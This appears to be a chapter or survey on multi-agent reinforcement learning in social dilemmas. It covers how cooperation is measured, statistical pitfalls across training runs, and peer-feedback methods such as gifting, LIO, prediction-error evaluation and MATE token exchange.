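Total rewards cannot be compared when the payoffs change. Altmann and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training, so they measured the agents' actions instead. Such measures reflect conduct more directly than outcomes do, but each leaves something out.

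The cooperation rate is the share of moves that are cooperative, but Altmann and colleagues count only rounds in which both agents cooperate. Wu averages how often each agent cooperates. If two agents take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects, their cooperation rate is 0 per cent by Altmann and colleagues' measure and 50 per cent by Wu's.

The rate also counts every cooperative move as useful. In the Collective Risk game from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each agent either contributes 1 point or keeps it, and everyone gets 2 points if at least half of the group contributes. The table shows one round with four agents. The last row rescales the total to run from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), which allows comparison between games and group sizes.

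| Agents contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Rescaled total | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

One contributor is worse for the group than none, and four are worse than two. The cooperation rate does not show this. The total is also incomplete, because it leaves out anything that happens after the game ends. In a resource game from the same paper, players get the highest total by holding back until the last round, when everyone takes as much as they can and leaves nothing.

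In Coin, the usual measure is the own-coin rate, the share of an agent's collected coins that match its own colour. Agents that collect coins regardless of colour score about 50 per cent with two colours and 25 per cent with four, so a rate of 60 per cent is a small improvement in the two-colour version and a large one in the four-colour version. The rate also doesn't depend on how many coins an agent collects, so an agent that picks up one coin of its own colour and then stands still scores 100 per cent.

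Punishment accuracy, from Wu, is the share of beam hits that land on agents with a negative reputation. If 60 per cent of the agents within range have a negative reputation, firing at random is 60 per cent accurate, so the score should be compared with that of agents that cannot see reputations. A hit also counts as accurate when the target's negative reputation is undeserved. The score partly reflects the experiment's design, because a fixed rule lowers the reputation of any agent seen firing at one in good standing. Accuracy also does not measure whether the target behaved better afterwards.

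Restraint is harder to measure because it is something an agent doesn't do. McKee and colleagues gave each agent an abstention score in a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches and an emptied patch never recovers. An agent scores 1 if it never eats the last apple in a patch before the final step. The more often and the earlier it does so, the lower its score. In one trained population, an agent whose social value orientation was 15 degrees higher scored about 0.1 more on average. An agent that never comes across a last apple also scores 1, so the score should be reported with the number of chances the agent had to eat one.

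To tell whether helping left an agent worse off, the experimenter compares what it earned with what it would have earned if it had not helped. The experimenter can estimate the difference by saving the simulation just before the helpful act, then continuing it many times with the act and many times without it. The result depends on when the comparison stops. Suppose an agent gives up 5 apples to clean the river and later eats 8 more because the orchard has recovered. It is 5 apples down when it leaves the river but 3 up at the end of the episode. The experimenter also has to measure the recipient's gain, because an agent can lose apples without benefiting anyone.

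Researchers who introduce a mechanism often report how much agents use it, such as how many gifts they give. Du and colleagues call these measures mechanism-based metrics. They can confirm that the mechanism is active, but agents could give each other many gifts without cooperating.

### When a good total misleads

Agents' results can improve without the agents learning to cooperate. The recovery in Harvest, for example, came from removing rivals, not from restraint. The selfish agents that McKee and colleagues trained started with returns below zero because they fired at one another constantly, and their returns improved quickly as they learned to stop. They never learned to harvest sustainably or to keep the river clean, even though the curve looks like the emergence of cooperation.

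McKee and colleagues built altruism into their agents. They gave each agent a target angle representing the desired split of reward between itself and the others, and subtracted a penalty from its reward when the actual split differed. They trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In some populations all agents had the same angle, and in others the angles varied around an average.

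| Population | Patch Harvest, total | Patch Harvest, equality | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All weighting self and others equally (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In the Harvest game, the altruists have the highest total reward by a wide margin, but it is about as concentrated as if 29 per cent of them had shared it all equally. Some agents had to eat the apples, even though every agent was built to prefer that the others get the reward. A few therefore specialised in collecting, while most kept the resource productive.

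Wu describes this result as altruists subsidising their self-interested peers, which is a fair account of who gave up reward and who gained it. But the lowest equality in the Harvest game came from populations in which every agent had the same altruistic preference, and equality was much higher in the mixed populations. Someone who saw only the returns from the uniform populations might wrongly conclude that the designer had built two kinds of agent.

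McKee and colleagues then compared median returns, which were higher in the mixed populations than in the uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in the Harvest game, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). This supports their view that diversity helps, but less strongly than the size of the differences suggests, because the two groups differed in their typical preference as well as in its variety. The uniform average combines equal numbers of selfish, equal-weighting and altruistic populations, while the mixed populations had average preferences ranging from 15° to 75°.

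### How selfish can agents be?

A good result also means less in an easy dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure how hard a dilemma is by having agents exchange a fixed share of their rewards. Each agent keeps a fraction $s$ of its own return and divides the rest equally among the others, so it learns from

$$R'_i = sR_i+\frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

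The self-interest level is the largest $s$ at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. With two agents, the formula is the same as Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial reward with $s=1-\alpha$. Agents with that reward cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when $\alpha$ is above one third, so the self-interest level is about 0.67. In a simple public goods game, where the group multiplies each contribution by $k$ and divides the result equally, the self-interest level is $k/N$. With $k=2$, agents can keep up to half of their reward and still prefer to cooperate in a group of four, but only 2 per cent in a group of 100. A feedback method therefore has to reduce self-interest much further to produce cooperation in the larger group.

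For a grid game, the level has to come from training. Willis and colleagues start with agents that have learned to act selfishly, lower $s$ in stages of 9,000 episodes, and look for the largest $s$ at which the group's total is not statistically worse than the best they measured. If selfish agents switch to cooperation under a given exchange, it is likely that agents starting from elsewhere would too. In one of their seven-agent games, the results over five training runs were:

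| Share kept, $s$ | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Standard deviation | 231 | 171 | 45 | 48 | 30 |

The level here is 0.29. An agent at this level keeps 29 per cent of its reward and passes about 12 per cent to each of the six others, so it still values its own reward about two and a half times as much as any one peer's.

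This estimate is biased because noise makes it harder to show that a result is statistically worse. With only five runs, the rule may give an $s$ that is too high, which makes the dilemma look milder than it is. The benchmark is also the best total these learners reached, which could be below the maximum the game allows.

The number of agents affects cooperation even when nobody exchanges rewards. In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that groups of two to four sustained the apple supply in all five runs, while in groups of five to seven it collapsed. Each agent in a small group bears enough of the damage from overeating to hold back. A feedback experiment with three agents in that environment could therefore produce excellent results even if the feedback had no effect.

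### Testing whether the feedback is the cause

When agents do better with feedback than the environment's difficulty would suggest, several explanations are possible. The experimenter can separate them by changing only the feedback. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, B's gift of 1.5 for each cooperative move is large enough for A to learn to cooperate. Each change in the table below brings the effect of cooperating on A's shaped reward back to −1, so A should learn to defect. If agents still cooperate after the change in a richer game, the last column gives a likely explanation.

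| Change | What it does to A | If cooperation survives anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback from the start | A is an independent learner | The environment, or retaliation within the game, makes cooperation pay |
| Feedback stops after training | A goes on learning without gifts | Cooperation now sustains itself, or A has not had time to unlearn it |
| Same gifts, random recipients or times | A gets as much, whatever it does | Extra reward matters, and the judgement of conduct doesn't |
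| Feedback hidden from the recipient | B pays, but A neither sees the gift nor learns from it | The feedback works by some other route, such as its effect on the giver |

The randomised version is underused. If B pays A 1.5 in a fraction $c$ of rounds, regardless of what A does, A's expected payoff is $1+2q-p+1.5c$. The gifts raise A's payoff, but $1.5c$ does not depend on $p$, so they give A no reason to cooperate. The experimenter should randomise from the beginning of training, because once all agents always cooperate, every possible recipient has earned the gift and shuffling the recipients changes almost nothing.

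The same idea would separate the effect of punishment from that of reduced crowding in Harvest. The beam would remove a randomly chosen agent instead of the one it hits, with the number of removals kept equal. If the apples recover just as well, having fewer agents harvesting is enough to explain the recovery, and learned restraint from being hit is not needed to explain it.

The most common test is a comparison with independent learners, but this can easily remove more than one component at once. Wu compared agents that had reputations with plain independent learners, which defected consistently in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The comparison shows that the reputation system as a whole made a difference. But the plain learners lacked both a reward for having a good reputation and the ability to see other agents' reputations. An extra group that could see reputations but earned nothing from its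 own would show which of the two was responsible.

After training, experimenters can remove feedback and either stop the agents from learning further or let them continue. Stopping learning tests whether the agents depend on feedback within an episode. Letting them continue tests whether selfish incentives gradually undo the cooperation. An agent with a fixed policy may look reliably prosocial only because it can no longer learn.

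How cooperative a model appears can also depend on when in training it is tested. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains a language model with a collective reward and tests it at many points in training on a public goods game without punishment. Contributions were 81 per cent of the endowment at training step 100, fell to 31 per cent by step 150 and recovered to between 50 and 53 per cent at the end.

All of these tests keep the same agents together. Whether the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar partners is a separate matter.

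### Reporting across training runs

Learning depends on chance, so the same method can succeed in one run and fail in the next. A run means training the whole group from a fresh random start, so recording more episodes from one trained group does not add runs. For example, the link between altruism and abstention described above comes from 100 episodes of a single population, chosen from those that had done well. The evidence for the link is good for that population, but it is weak evidence that the method generally produces it.

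McKee and colleagues trained four uniform populations for each preference, Wu used 10 runs per condition, and Altmann and colleagues used 20. If a method fails in one run out of four, an experiment with five runs has a 24 per cent chance of containing no failures, compared with 0.3 per cent for an experiment with 20 runs.

Averages are especially misleading in social dilemmas because groups tend to end up either cooperating or defecting almost all the time. Suppose that in 10 of 20 runs both agents learn always to cooperate and earn 2 per round, and in the other 10 they always defect and earn 1. The average payoff is 1.5 and the average cooperation rate is 50 per cent. Agents that cooperate at random half the time in every run produce the same two averages. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean payoff of the split runs is about 1.26 to 1.74, which contains none of the individual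 runs' payoffs, and adding runs would only narrow it around 1.5.

When totals cannot fall much below zero, a standard deviation as large as the mean is a sign that the mean may not represent the individual runs. The column for $s=0.46$ in the self-interest experiment has a mean of 208 and a standard deviation of 231. Two runs near 520, about what the cooperative settings earned, and three near zero would give the same mean and a similar spread. If that is what happened, no run earned close to 208. In Cleanup, the mixed populations that averaged 60° in the experiment by McKee and colleagues also have a standard deviation about as large as the mean, at 335 and 319 respectively.

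Plotting each run separately shows any split between them. The experimenter can then report the average within each cluster and the share of runs that cooperated, using a threshold chosen before training. Other measures must be plotted and reported this way too, not just the total. When Wu's agents relied only on their own observations of one another, different runs collected similar numbers of apples but at very different times in the episode, so the variation was clear in sustainability but barely visible in utility.

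## Letting agents reward one another

Gifting is the simplest form of peer feedback to build. The experimenter gives each agent one extra action, which passes reward to a peer. The agents must learn from their own rewards whether and when giving is worthwhile.

### Gifts in Harvest

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a gifting beam to a ten-agent version of Harvest, alongside the usual time-out beam. Firing the gifting beam splits 1 point equally among all agents within range. The agents look alike to one another, so none can single out a peer that held back from harvesting earlier. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for where the gifted points come from.

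| Rule | Cost to the giver | Limit on giving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 point per gift | None | Brief dip, then best performance from about episode 2,500 |
| Fixed budget | None | 40 points per episode | Depletion from about episode 1,500 to 3,500, as without gifts |
| Replenishable budget | None | 1 point for every 2 apples eaten | Same as the fixed budget |

Neither budget rule helped. The reported returns include gifts, so gifts alone could have raised the average by up to 40 points under the fixed budget. The average still fell as far as it did without gifting, and so did sustainability, which counts only apples.

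Zero-sum gifting prevented the collapse, but largely for a reason unrelated to rewarding good behaviour. During training, agents take some actions at random, and an agent that gives a random gift loses a point if anyone is in range. It can avoid this loss by hitting whoever is in front of it with the time-out beam. Lupu and Precup believe that zero-sum agents therefore learned to aim before apples became scarce. For most of the depletion phase, these agents fired the beam about a quarter as often as agents without gifting, yet kept more rivals out of play. Under every rule, the groups ended up with the same average number of agents in play. The apples recovered mainly because fewer agents were harvesting at once, as in the original Harvest experiment.

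There is also some evidence of restraint. Lupu and Precup took agents saved at different points in training and tested them with both beams disabled. All of them eventually became greedy, but the zero-sum agents did so more slowly between episodes 1,500 and 3,000. Lupu and Precup attribute this to gifts that encouraged restraint. But these agents had also trained with fewer rivals in play, which gave them less reason to grab apples quickly. Testing a beam that takes a point from its user but delivers nothing would distinguish between the two explanations. If the apples recovered just as well, the gifts would not have mattered as feedback. The evidence is also limited because each curve averages only four training runs, each with different settings.

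Under all three rules, agents eventually stopped giving. Those with an empty budget still chose the gift action occasionally, but only to stand still. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, a 2026 paper, reuses the zero-sum and fixed-budget rules but makes giving a separate yes-or-no decision, so a gift no longer uses up the agent's turn. Under the zero-sum rule, giving still reduces the giver's own reward.

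### Gifts in Stag Hunts

A gift that soon disappears can still be useful if cooperation pays for itself once it has started. Wang and colleagues, in their 2021 work on gifting, tested this in Stag Hunts. Two agents that hunt together get 2 each. Foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone pays $r$, which is negative. If the partner hunts with probability $q$, hunting is better than foraging when

$$2q+r(1-q)>1, \quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

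At $r=-6$, the partner must hunt more than 87.5 per cent of the time. The threshold is 75 per cent at $r=-2$ and about 92 per cent at $r=-10$.

The game has two Nash equilibria, both agents hunting and both foraging, in which neither agent gains by changing its action alone. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning leads to it. If both agents start with the same probability of hunting and learn at the same speed, the basin for mutual hunting at $r=-6$ runs from 87.5 to 100 per cent. Below that, both learn to forage. If they start at different probabilities, the result can depend on which agent changes faster. For example, if one starts at 95 per cent and the other at 60 per cent, the first initially learns to hunt less often and the second to hunt more often.

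Zero-sum gifting doesn't add new equilibria to a game played once. Whatever the others do, an agent that gives $g$ would be better off by $g$ if it took the same action without giving. No agent gives at equilibrium, so the equilibria are those of the original game. Gifts can only affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

Wang and colleagues describe gifts as reducing the recipient's risk. In a game played once, though, the recipient gets the same gift whether it hunts or forages, so the threshold stays at 87.5 per cent. In their mathematical analysis, gifting enlarges the basin by changing how the giver learns. Their agents keep a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities. The policy gradient changes each score by the action's probability times its payoff minus the agent's average payoff, with the subtraction done first. Suppose both agents hunt 75 per cent of the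 time at $r=-6$ and give 10 points in a fifth of rounds. Before gifts are counted, hunting yields 0 points on average and foraging yields 1.

| Action | Probability | Payoff | Payoff minus average | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 0.60 | 0 | +1.75 | +1.05 |
| Forage | 0.20 | 1 | +2.75 | +0.55 |
| Hunt and give | 0.15 | −10 | −8.25 | −1.24 |
| Forage and give | 0.05 | −9 | −7.25 | −0.36 |

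The payoffs leave out gifts received, which add 2 to every row and so don't change how the actions compare. Giving lowers the agent's average payoff to −1.75, so hunting and foraging without a gift are both better than average. Hunting is reinforced more because the agent does it more often, and the overall probability of hunting rises. Without gifts, the same agents would learn to hunt less, since hunting has a lower payoff than foraging. The effect fades as the agents stop giving, but it can raise the probability of hunting past the threshold first. It favours whichever action is already more common, so it helps when agents start out hunting more than half the time but less than the threshold.

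The experiments used Q-learning, which does not follow this gradient exactly, so this explanation may not fully apply to them. Wang and colleagues trained 1,024 pairs of agents in each condition, with gifts of 10 points. Assurance is a milder version of the game in which an agent gets 0 whether it hunts alone or forages alone.

| Game | Threshold for hunting | Both hunt, no gifting | Both hunt, gifting |
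|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 33% | 56.8% | 63.3% |
| Stag Hunt, $r=-2$ | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Stag Hunt, $r=-6$ | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, $r=-10$ | 92% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped most where the penalty for hunting alone was largest. The small decline at $r=-2$ is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance, although Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder. At $r=-6$, gifting raised the success rate from 7.8 to 12.1 per cent with three players and from 5.1 to 7.4 per cent with four. Even with gifting, about four in five pairs in the Stag Hunts ended up foraging.

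In a Stag Hunt, gifts only have to last until hunting the stag becomes each agent's best choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because defecting earns more reward whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation has no basin of attraction for gifts to enlarge. Gifts would have to continue, and the giver would need a reason to keep giving.

### Why selfish learners stop giving

Whether giving pays depends on how soon the recipient responds. Suppose B keeps cooperating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma while A defects, so B earns S = 0 per round. B can spend $c$ on feedback which, with probability $p$, turns A into a cooperator from the next round onwards. B would then earn R = 2 per round. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a long episode, the expected gain is

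$$p(R-S)(0.95+0.95^2+\dots)=p\times 2\times 19=38p.$$

Giving a reward is worthwhile for B if $c$ is below $38p$. If B has a one-in-ten chance of changing A's behaviour, the limit is 3.8 points, nearly twice what B gets from a round of mutual cooperation. In an episode of only five rounds, the limit falls to about $7p$.

If A changes its policy only between episodes, however, $p$ is zero within the episode, so giving lowers B's return by $c$ and brings B no gain in that episode. Even if A cooperates more in the next episode, B benefits whether or not it gives again, and giving again still lowers its return by $c$. If giving is free, B has no incentive to stop, but it also has no incentive to direct its gifts at cooperators.

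Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in a two-agent Escape Room, where one agent had to pull a lever so that the other could leave. Policy-gradient agents that could give each other rewards failed to cooperate. They also tested a giver that kept its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes, then learned from the rewards it earned afterwards. This agent learned to give, which supports the idea that the usual horizon is too short. But it learned slowly, and the method needed a recipient that learned quickly.

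### Learning through the recipient's update

Yang and colleagues' main solution, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), calculates how a gift will change the recipient's policy. Each LIO agent has an ordinary policy and a separate neural network called an incentive function. This network takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a gift for each of the other agents, between zero and a maximum that the designer sets.

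Training alternates between the two parts. The agents first play an episode, and each recipient $j$ adds the gifts it receives to its environment reward. It then makes a normal policy-gradient update:

$$\hat\theta_j=\theta_j+\beta\sum_t G_{j,t}\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\log\pi_j(a_{j,t}\mid o_{j,t}).$$

Here $\theta_j$ are the recipient's policy parameters, $\beta$ is its learning rate, and $G_{j,t}$ is its return from step $t$ onwards, including gifts. The new parameters $\hat\theta_j$ therefore depend on the giver's gifts.

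The agents next play a second episode with their updated policies. Giver $i$ measures $J_i$, its own environment return in that episode, and uses the chain rule to work out how its incentive parameters $\eta_i$ affected it:

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial\eta_i}=\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{\partial\hat\theta_j}{\partial\eta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial\hat\theta_j}.$$

The first factor is how the gifts change the recipient's new policy, and the second is how that policy affects the giver's return. The giver then adjusts its incentive function to increase $J_i$ minus a penalty equal to a weight $\alpha$ times the discounted total of its gifts in the first episode.

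In the Prisoner's Dilemma this works out simply. Let A cooperate with probability $\theta$, and let B pay it $g_C$ for cooperating and $g_D$ for defecting. Cooperating costs A 1 point, so A's update is

$$\hat\theta=\theta+\beta(g_C-g_D-1).$$

B gains 2 points whenever A cooperates instead of defecting. Raising $g_C$ by 1 therefore raises B's expected payoff in the next episode by $2\beta$ per round, and raising $g_D$ by 1 lowers it by the same amount. As a result, B learns to reward cooperation more and defection less. Once $g_C$ exceeds $g_D$ by more than 1, A learns to cooperate. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation this way, but their proof leaves out any penalty for giving rewards.

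The weight $\alpha$ on that cost makes a large difference. If $\beta$ is 0.001 and A cooperates half the time, raising $g_C$ by 1 brings B an extra 0.002 per round after one update, but B gives away an extra 0.5 per round. That is 250 times the gain, so $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.004 for B to start giving. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment and to 0.0001 in Cleanup. They found that too large a weight drives gifts to zero before anyone has learned their effect, while a weight of zero can lead to wasteful giving. A small weight is partly justified because LIO looks only one update ahead and misses the gains from later ones. But it also means that LIO agents learned to give when their gifts counted almost nothing against them, and the experimenter in effect supplied most of the reward they gave.

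How much agents lose by giving rewards may also affect which roles they take. In comments published by NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer suggested that agents settle into different roles because those doing the work come to lose a lot by giving. With a smaller loss, the roles might be less distinct and the group's return lower.

### What LIO agents achieved

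In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 4 per round in 20 runs. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with a plain policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The total was near 3, more than the 2 from mutual defection, but nearly all of it went to the LIO agent. The partner received almost no reward from the environment, and only the LIO agent's rewards made cooperation worthwhile for it.

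In Escape Room, LIO agents approached the optimal total reward of 9 with two agents and 8 with three, again over 20 runs. Plain policy-gradient agents had negative totals. Letting them reward one another through an extra action sometimes worked, but the results varied widely between runs. In the LIO groups, some agents pulled the lever while another rewarded them and left through the door.

The recipient did not always benefit, however. In the two-agent version with fixed roles, an agent lost 1 point for pulling the lever and none for staying put. The agent at the lever ended up with a negative average reward even after gifts, although the group's total was near its maximum. Yang and colleagues explain that early gifts had made this agent likely to pull the lever, and it then explored too rarely to go back to staying put. The result is therefore weak evidence that small gifts can sustain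 cooperation among agents that keep exploring.

The Cleanup experiment used two agents, small maps and only 50 steps per episode. Yang and colleagues removed the time-out beam and let each agent see the whole map. Over five runs, LIO agents collected more apples than inequity-averse agents or actor-critic agents that could give rewards as an action, and almost as many as agents trained centrally on the joint reward. One LIO agent cleaned the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

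To find out what the incentive function rewarded, Yang and colleagues periodically tested the harvesting agent with two scripted partners. One cleaned waste, and the other fired its cleaning beam but missed. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, the harvester gave much more reward for successful cleaning than for misses. After episode 40,000 it also rewarded misses, so a new partner could receive rewards without cleaning anything. The partner it trained with had probably stopped missing by then, so the incentive function no longer had examples of misses to learn from.

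LIO also needs a lot of information. In its basic form, each giver has access to the other agents' parameters and learning updates. A decentralised version instead estimates a peer's policy from its actions and simulates the update. This version also solved the two- and three-agent Escape Rooms, though more slowly, and the giver still had to know its peers' observations and rewards, and that they learned by policy gradient. Agents with different owners would rarely have all this information about one another. The maximum gift also has to suit the size of the game's rewards.

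Opponent-shaping methods look ahead in a similar way but influence a peer through ordinary actions. One such method, LOLA (2018), takes account of the other agent's next update. The 2026 paper *AI Finds A Way* describes how agents trained with LOLA rediscovered tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Learning-aware policy gradients are a later opponent-shaping method that also works without reward transfers.

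### Prediction errors as feedback

Instead of learning what to pay, agents can send one another a fixed measure of how the latest step turned out for them. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, use the agent's prediction error:

$$z_k=r_k+\gamma Q_k(\text{next step})-Q_k(\text{this step}).$$

$Q_k$ is agent $k$'s estimate of its future return. The error $z_k$ is positive if the step went better than expected and negative if it went worse. Each agent averages the errors it receives from its peers, multiplies the average by a weight $w$ that the designer sets, and adds the result to its own reward.

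The Prisoner's Dilemma that Hostallero and colleagues used shows the effect clearly. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The table gives one agent's payoff before and after peer evaluation.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 → 3.11 | 0 → 0.10 |
| Agent defects | 4 → 1.11 | 1 → −1.90 |

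Cooperation is now better in both columns. A partner that expects mutual cooperation predicts a payoff of 3, so if the agent defects and the partner gets 0, the prediction error is −3. With a weight of 1, this reduces the defector's total from 4 to 1, close to the measured 1.11. The method can also start cooperation. A partner used to mutual defection expects 1, and if the agent unexpectedly cooperates, the partner gets 4 and sends back +3. In either case, cooperating instead of defecting improves the agent's evaluation by 3 and lowers its own payoff by 1, so any weight above one third makes cooperation better.

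The errors are close to zero when everyone behaves as expected, and Hostallero and colleagues saw them shrink during training. Cooperation can continue with little feedback because defecting would produce a large negative error. The weight works much like a built-in prosocial preference.

Agents keep two sets of estimates. They use one, trained on the original reward, to evaluate peers, and the other, trained on the reshaped reward, to choose actions. With only one set, the evaluations an agent received would influence those it sent, and an early mistake could keep passing between agents. In one version of a pursuit game, agents with two sets hunted together, while agents with one set saved energy instead, as did independent learners.

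Prediction errors also worked better than sharing immediate rewards in a game where eight agents in a ring passed gems to their neighbours, and led to the highest total reward over five or six runs. Both agents lost a point each time a gem was passed, and some gems had to go through agents that already had enough. Sharing immediate rewards amplified this penalty, while prediction errors also included later benefits. But independent learners did surprisingly well in another version of the pursuit game, so feedback was less important there.

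### Later versions and the four questions

Some later work changes the giver's incentive or what the agents give. *PIMAEX*, a 2025 paper on exploration, rewards an agent with a share of a peer's reward in proportion to its influence on that peer's behaviour. This gives the agent an immediate reason to influence others for the better, but that reason comes from the designer. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also from 2025, notes that gifting research treats a gift as a number added to a reward, whereas an agent might give a peer something it needs to complete a task. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) leaves rewards unchanged and has the agent model its opponent. Altmann and colleagues group LIO with methods that assume full observability, whereas their own work is for agents that see only part of the environment.

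The four questions about feedback mechanisms have different answers for each of the main methods.

| | Zero-sum gifting | LIO | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | The giver, if it judges at all | The giver's incentive function | Every peer that sends an evaluation |
| By what rule? | One learned from the giver's return within an episode | One learned through the recipient's update | A fixed formula |
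| Why does the recipient care? | The experimenter adds gifts to its reward | The experimenter adds gifts to its reward | The designer adds evaluations to its reward, with a chosen weight |
| Why does the giver bother? | Exploration at first, then usually no reason | Its environment return rises, and gifts cost it little | It has no choice, because the algorithm sends the evaluation |

In all three methods, the recipient has to accept the feedback, which leaves the recipient open to manipulation. If agents could choose their own evaluations, a selfish one would gain by exaggerating its disappointment, since sending an evaluation doesn't reduce its own reward and its peers can't easily check whether the evaluation is accurate. A LIO agent already chooses its gifts, and it used them to get a policy-gradient partner to cooperate while the LIO agent defected. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021)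 warns that an agent able to reshape a peer's rewards could teach the peer policies that go against the peer's interests. Yang and colleagues suggest letting recipients refuse some gifts, depending on how the giver behaves.

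## Exchanging rewards by a fixed protocol

Agents with a gift action soon stop giving, and LIO agents need to know a lot about how their partners learn. A designer can avoid both problems by using a fixed set of rules, called a protocol, instead of letting the agents decide when to give. After every step, the agents exchange messages according to the protocol, which also determines how the messages change each agent's reward. The agents learn only how to act in the environment.

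### Tokens that the receiver can reject

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, introduced a protocol called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE). A token is an amount of reward, $x$, that the designer fixes in advance. After each step, an agent calculates its prediction error, as in peer evaluation, from its value estimate, meaning its estimate of its future return. If the error is zero or more, the step went at least as well as the agent expected, and it sends a token to each neighbour, meaning each agent it can communicate with. Every neighbour adds $x$ to its own latest reward and recalculates its own prediction error. If the result is zero or more, the neighbour accepts the token and sends back $+x$. Otherwise it rejects the token and sends back $-x$. The agent then learns from

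$$r+\max(\text{tokens received})+\min(\text{responses received}).$$

It therefore counts only one token, however many arrive, and only the worst response.

Suppose four agents play Coin with a token of 1, and red takes a blue coin. Red gets 1 point and blue loses 2. Ignoring any change in the agents' value estimates, red sends everyone a token. Blue's result is then −2 + 1 = −1, so blue rejects the token, which counts as −1 for red. The other two agents lost nothing, so they accept, which counts as +1 each, and they also send tokens of their own. The three responses add up to 1, but the protocol uses the minimum, −1. Red therefore learns from 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the sum of its point for the coin, a token received and the minimum response. If no one had taken the coin, everyone would have accepted red's token, and red would have learned from 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Phan and colleagues chose the minimum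 so that satisfied neighbours could not outvote a dissatisfied one.

The receiver's response to a token depends on its own situation, not on what the sender did. In Harvest, if A eats an apple in the same step that C's beam hits B, B's prospects fall and it may reject A's token, even though A did nothing to B.

In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), MATE and LIO were among the best methods in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Over 20 runs, MATE had the highest group reward in Coin and in twelve-agent Harvest. Independent learners did about as well in six-agent Harvest, so that version cannot show an effect of the tokens. The paper also tested agents that used the same tokens and rules but compared each reward with their past average instead of using the prediction error. These agents drifted to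 mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so extra reward was not enough, and cooperation also depended on how agents judged their situation.

### How large the token must be

Altmann and colleagues give the payoffs that MATE produces in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When both agents cooperate, each receives a token and an acceptance. When only one defects, the defector sends a token, and the cooperator keeps the token but replies with a rejection. Each cell of the payoff table shows the agent's own payoff.

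| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $R+2x$ | $S+x$ |
| Agent defects | $T-x$ | $P$ |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if $R+2x\ge T-x$, which means $x\ge (T-R)/3$. Against a defector, it requires $S+x\ge P$, or $x\ge P-S$. The token has to meet both conditions:

$$x\ge\max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}.$$

With the standard payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, $P-S$ is 1 and $(T-R)/3$ is one third, so the token must be at least 1. As with gifts, multiplying every payoff by ten raises the threshold to 10, so a token of 1 is then too small.

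| Payoff with a token of 1 | Original, other cooperates | Original, other defects | Times ten, other cooperates | Times ten, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 1 | 29 | 10 |

In the original game, the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the other agent defects, and any larger token would favour cooperation. In the rescaled game, defecting is better whatever the other agent does. A token of 5 would make the rescaled game a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is better only if the other agent cooperates more than half the time.

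The derivation assumes that two defectors exchange no tokens, which the protocol doesn't guarantee. Once an agent's value estimate has adjusted to steady mutual defection, its prediction error is zero, which is enough for it to send and accept tokens. Two defectors would then get $P+2x$ each, and no positive token could make cooperating with a defector the better choice. With a token of 1, mutual cooperation would still be stable once reached. The threshold is therefore a useful guide to the token's size but doesn't ensure that agents will start to cooperate.

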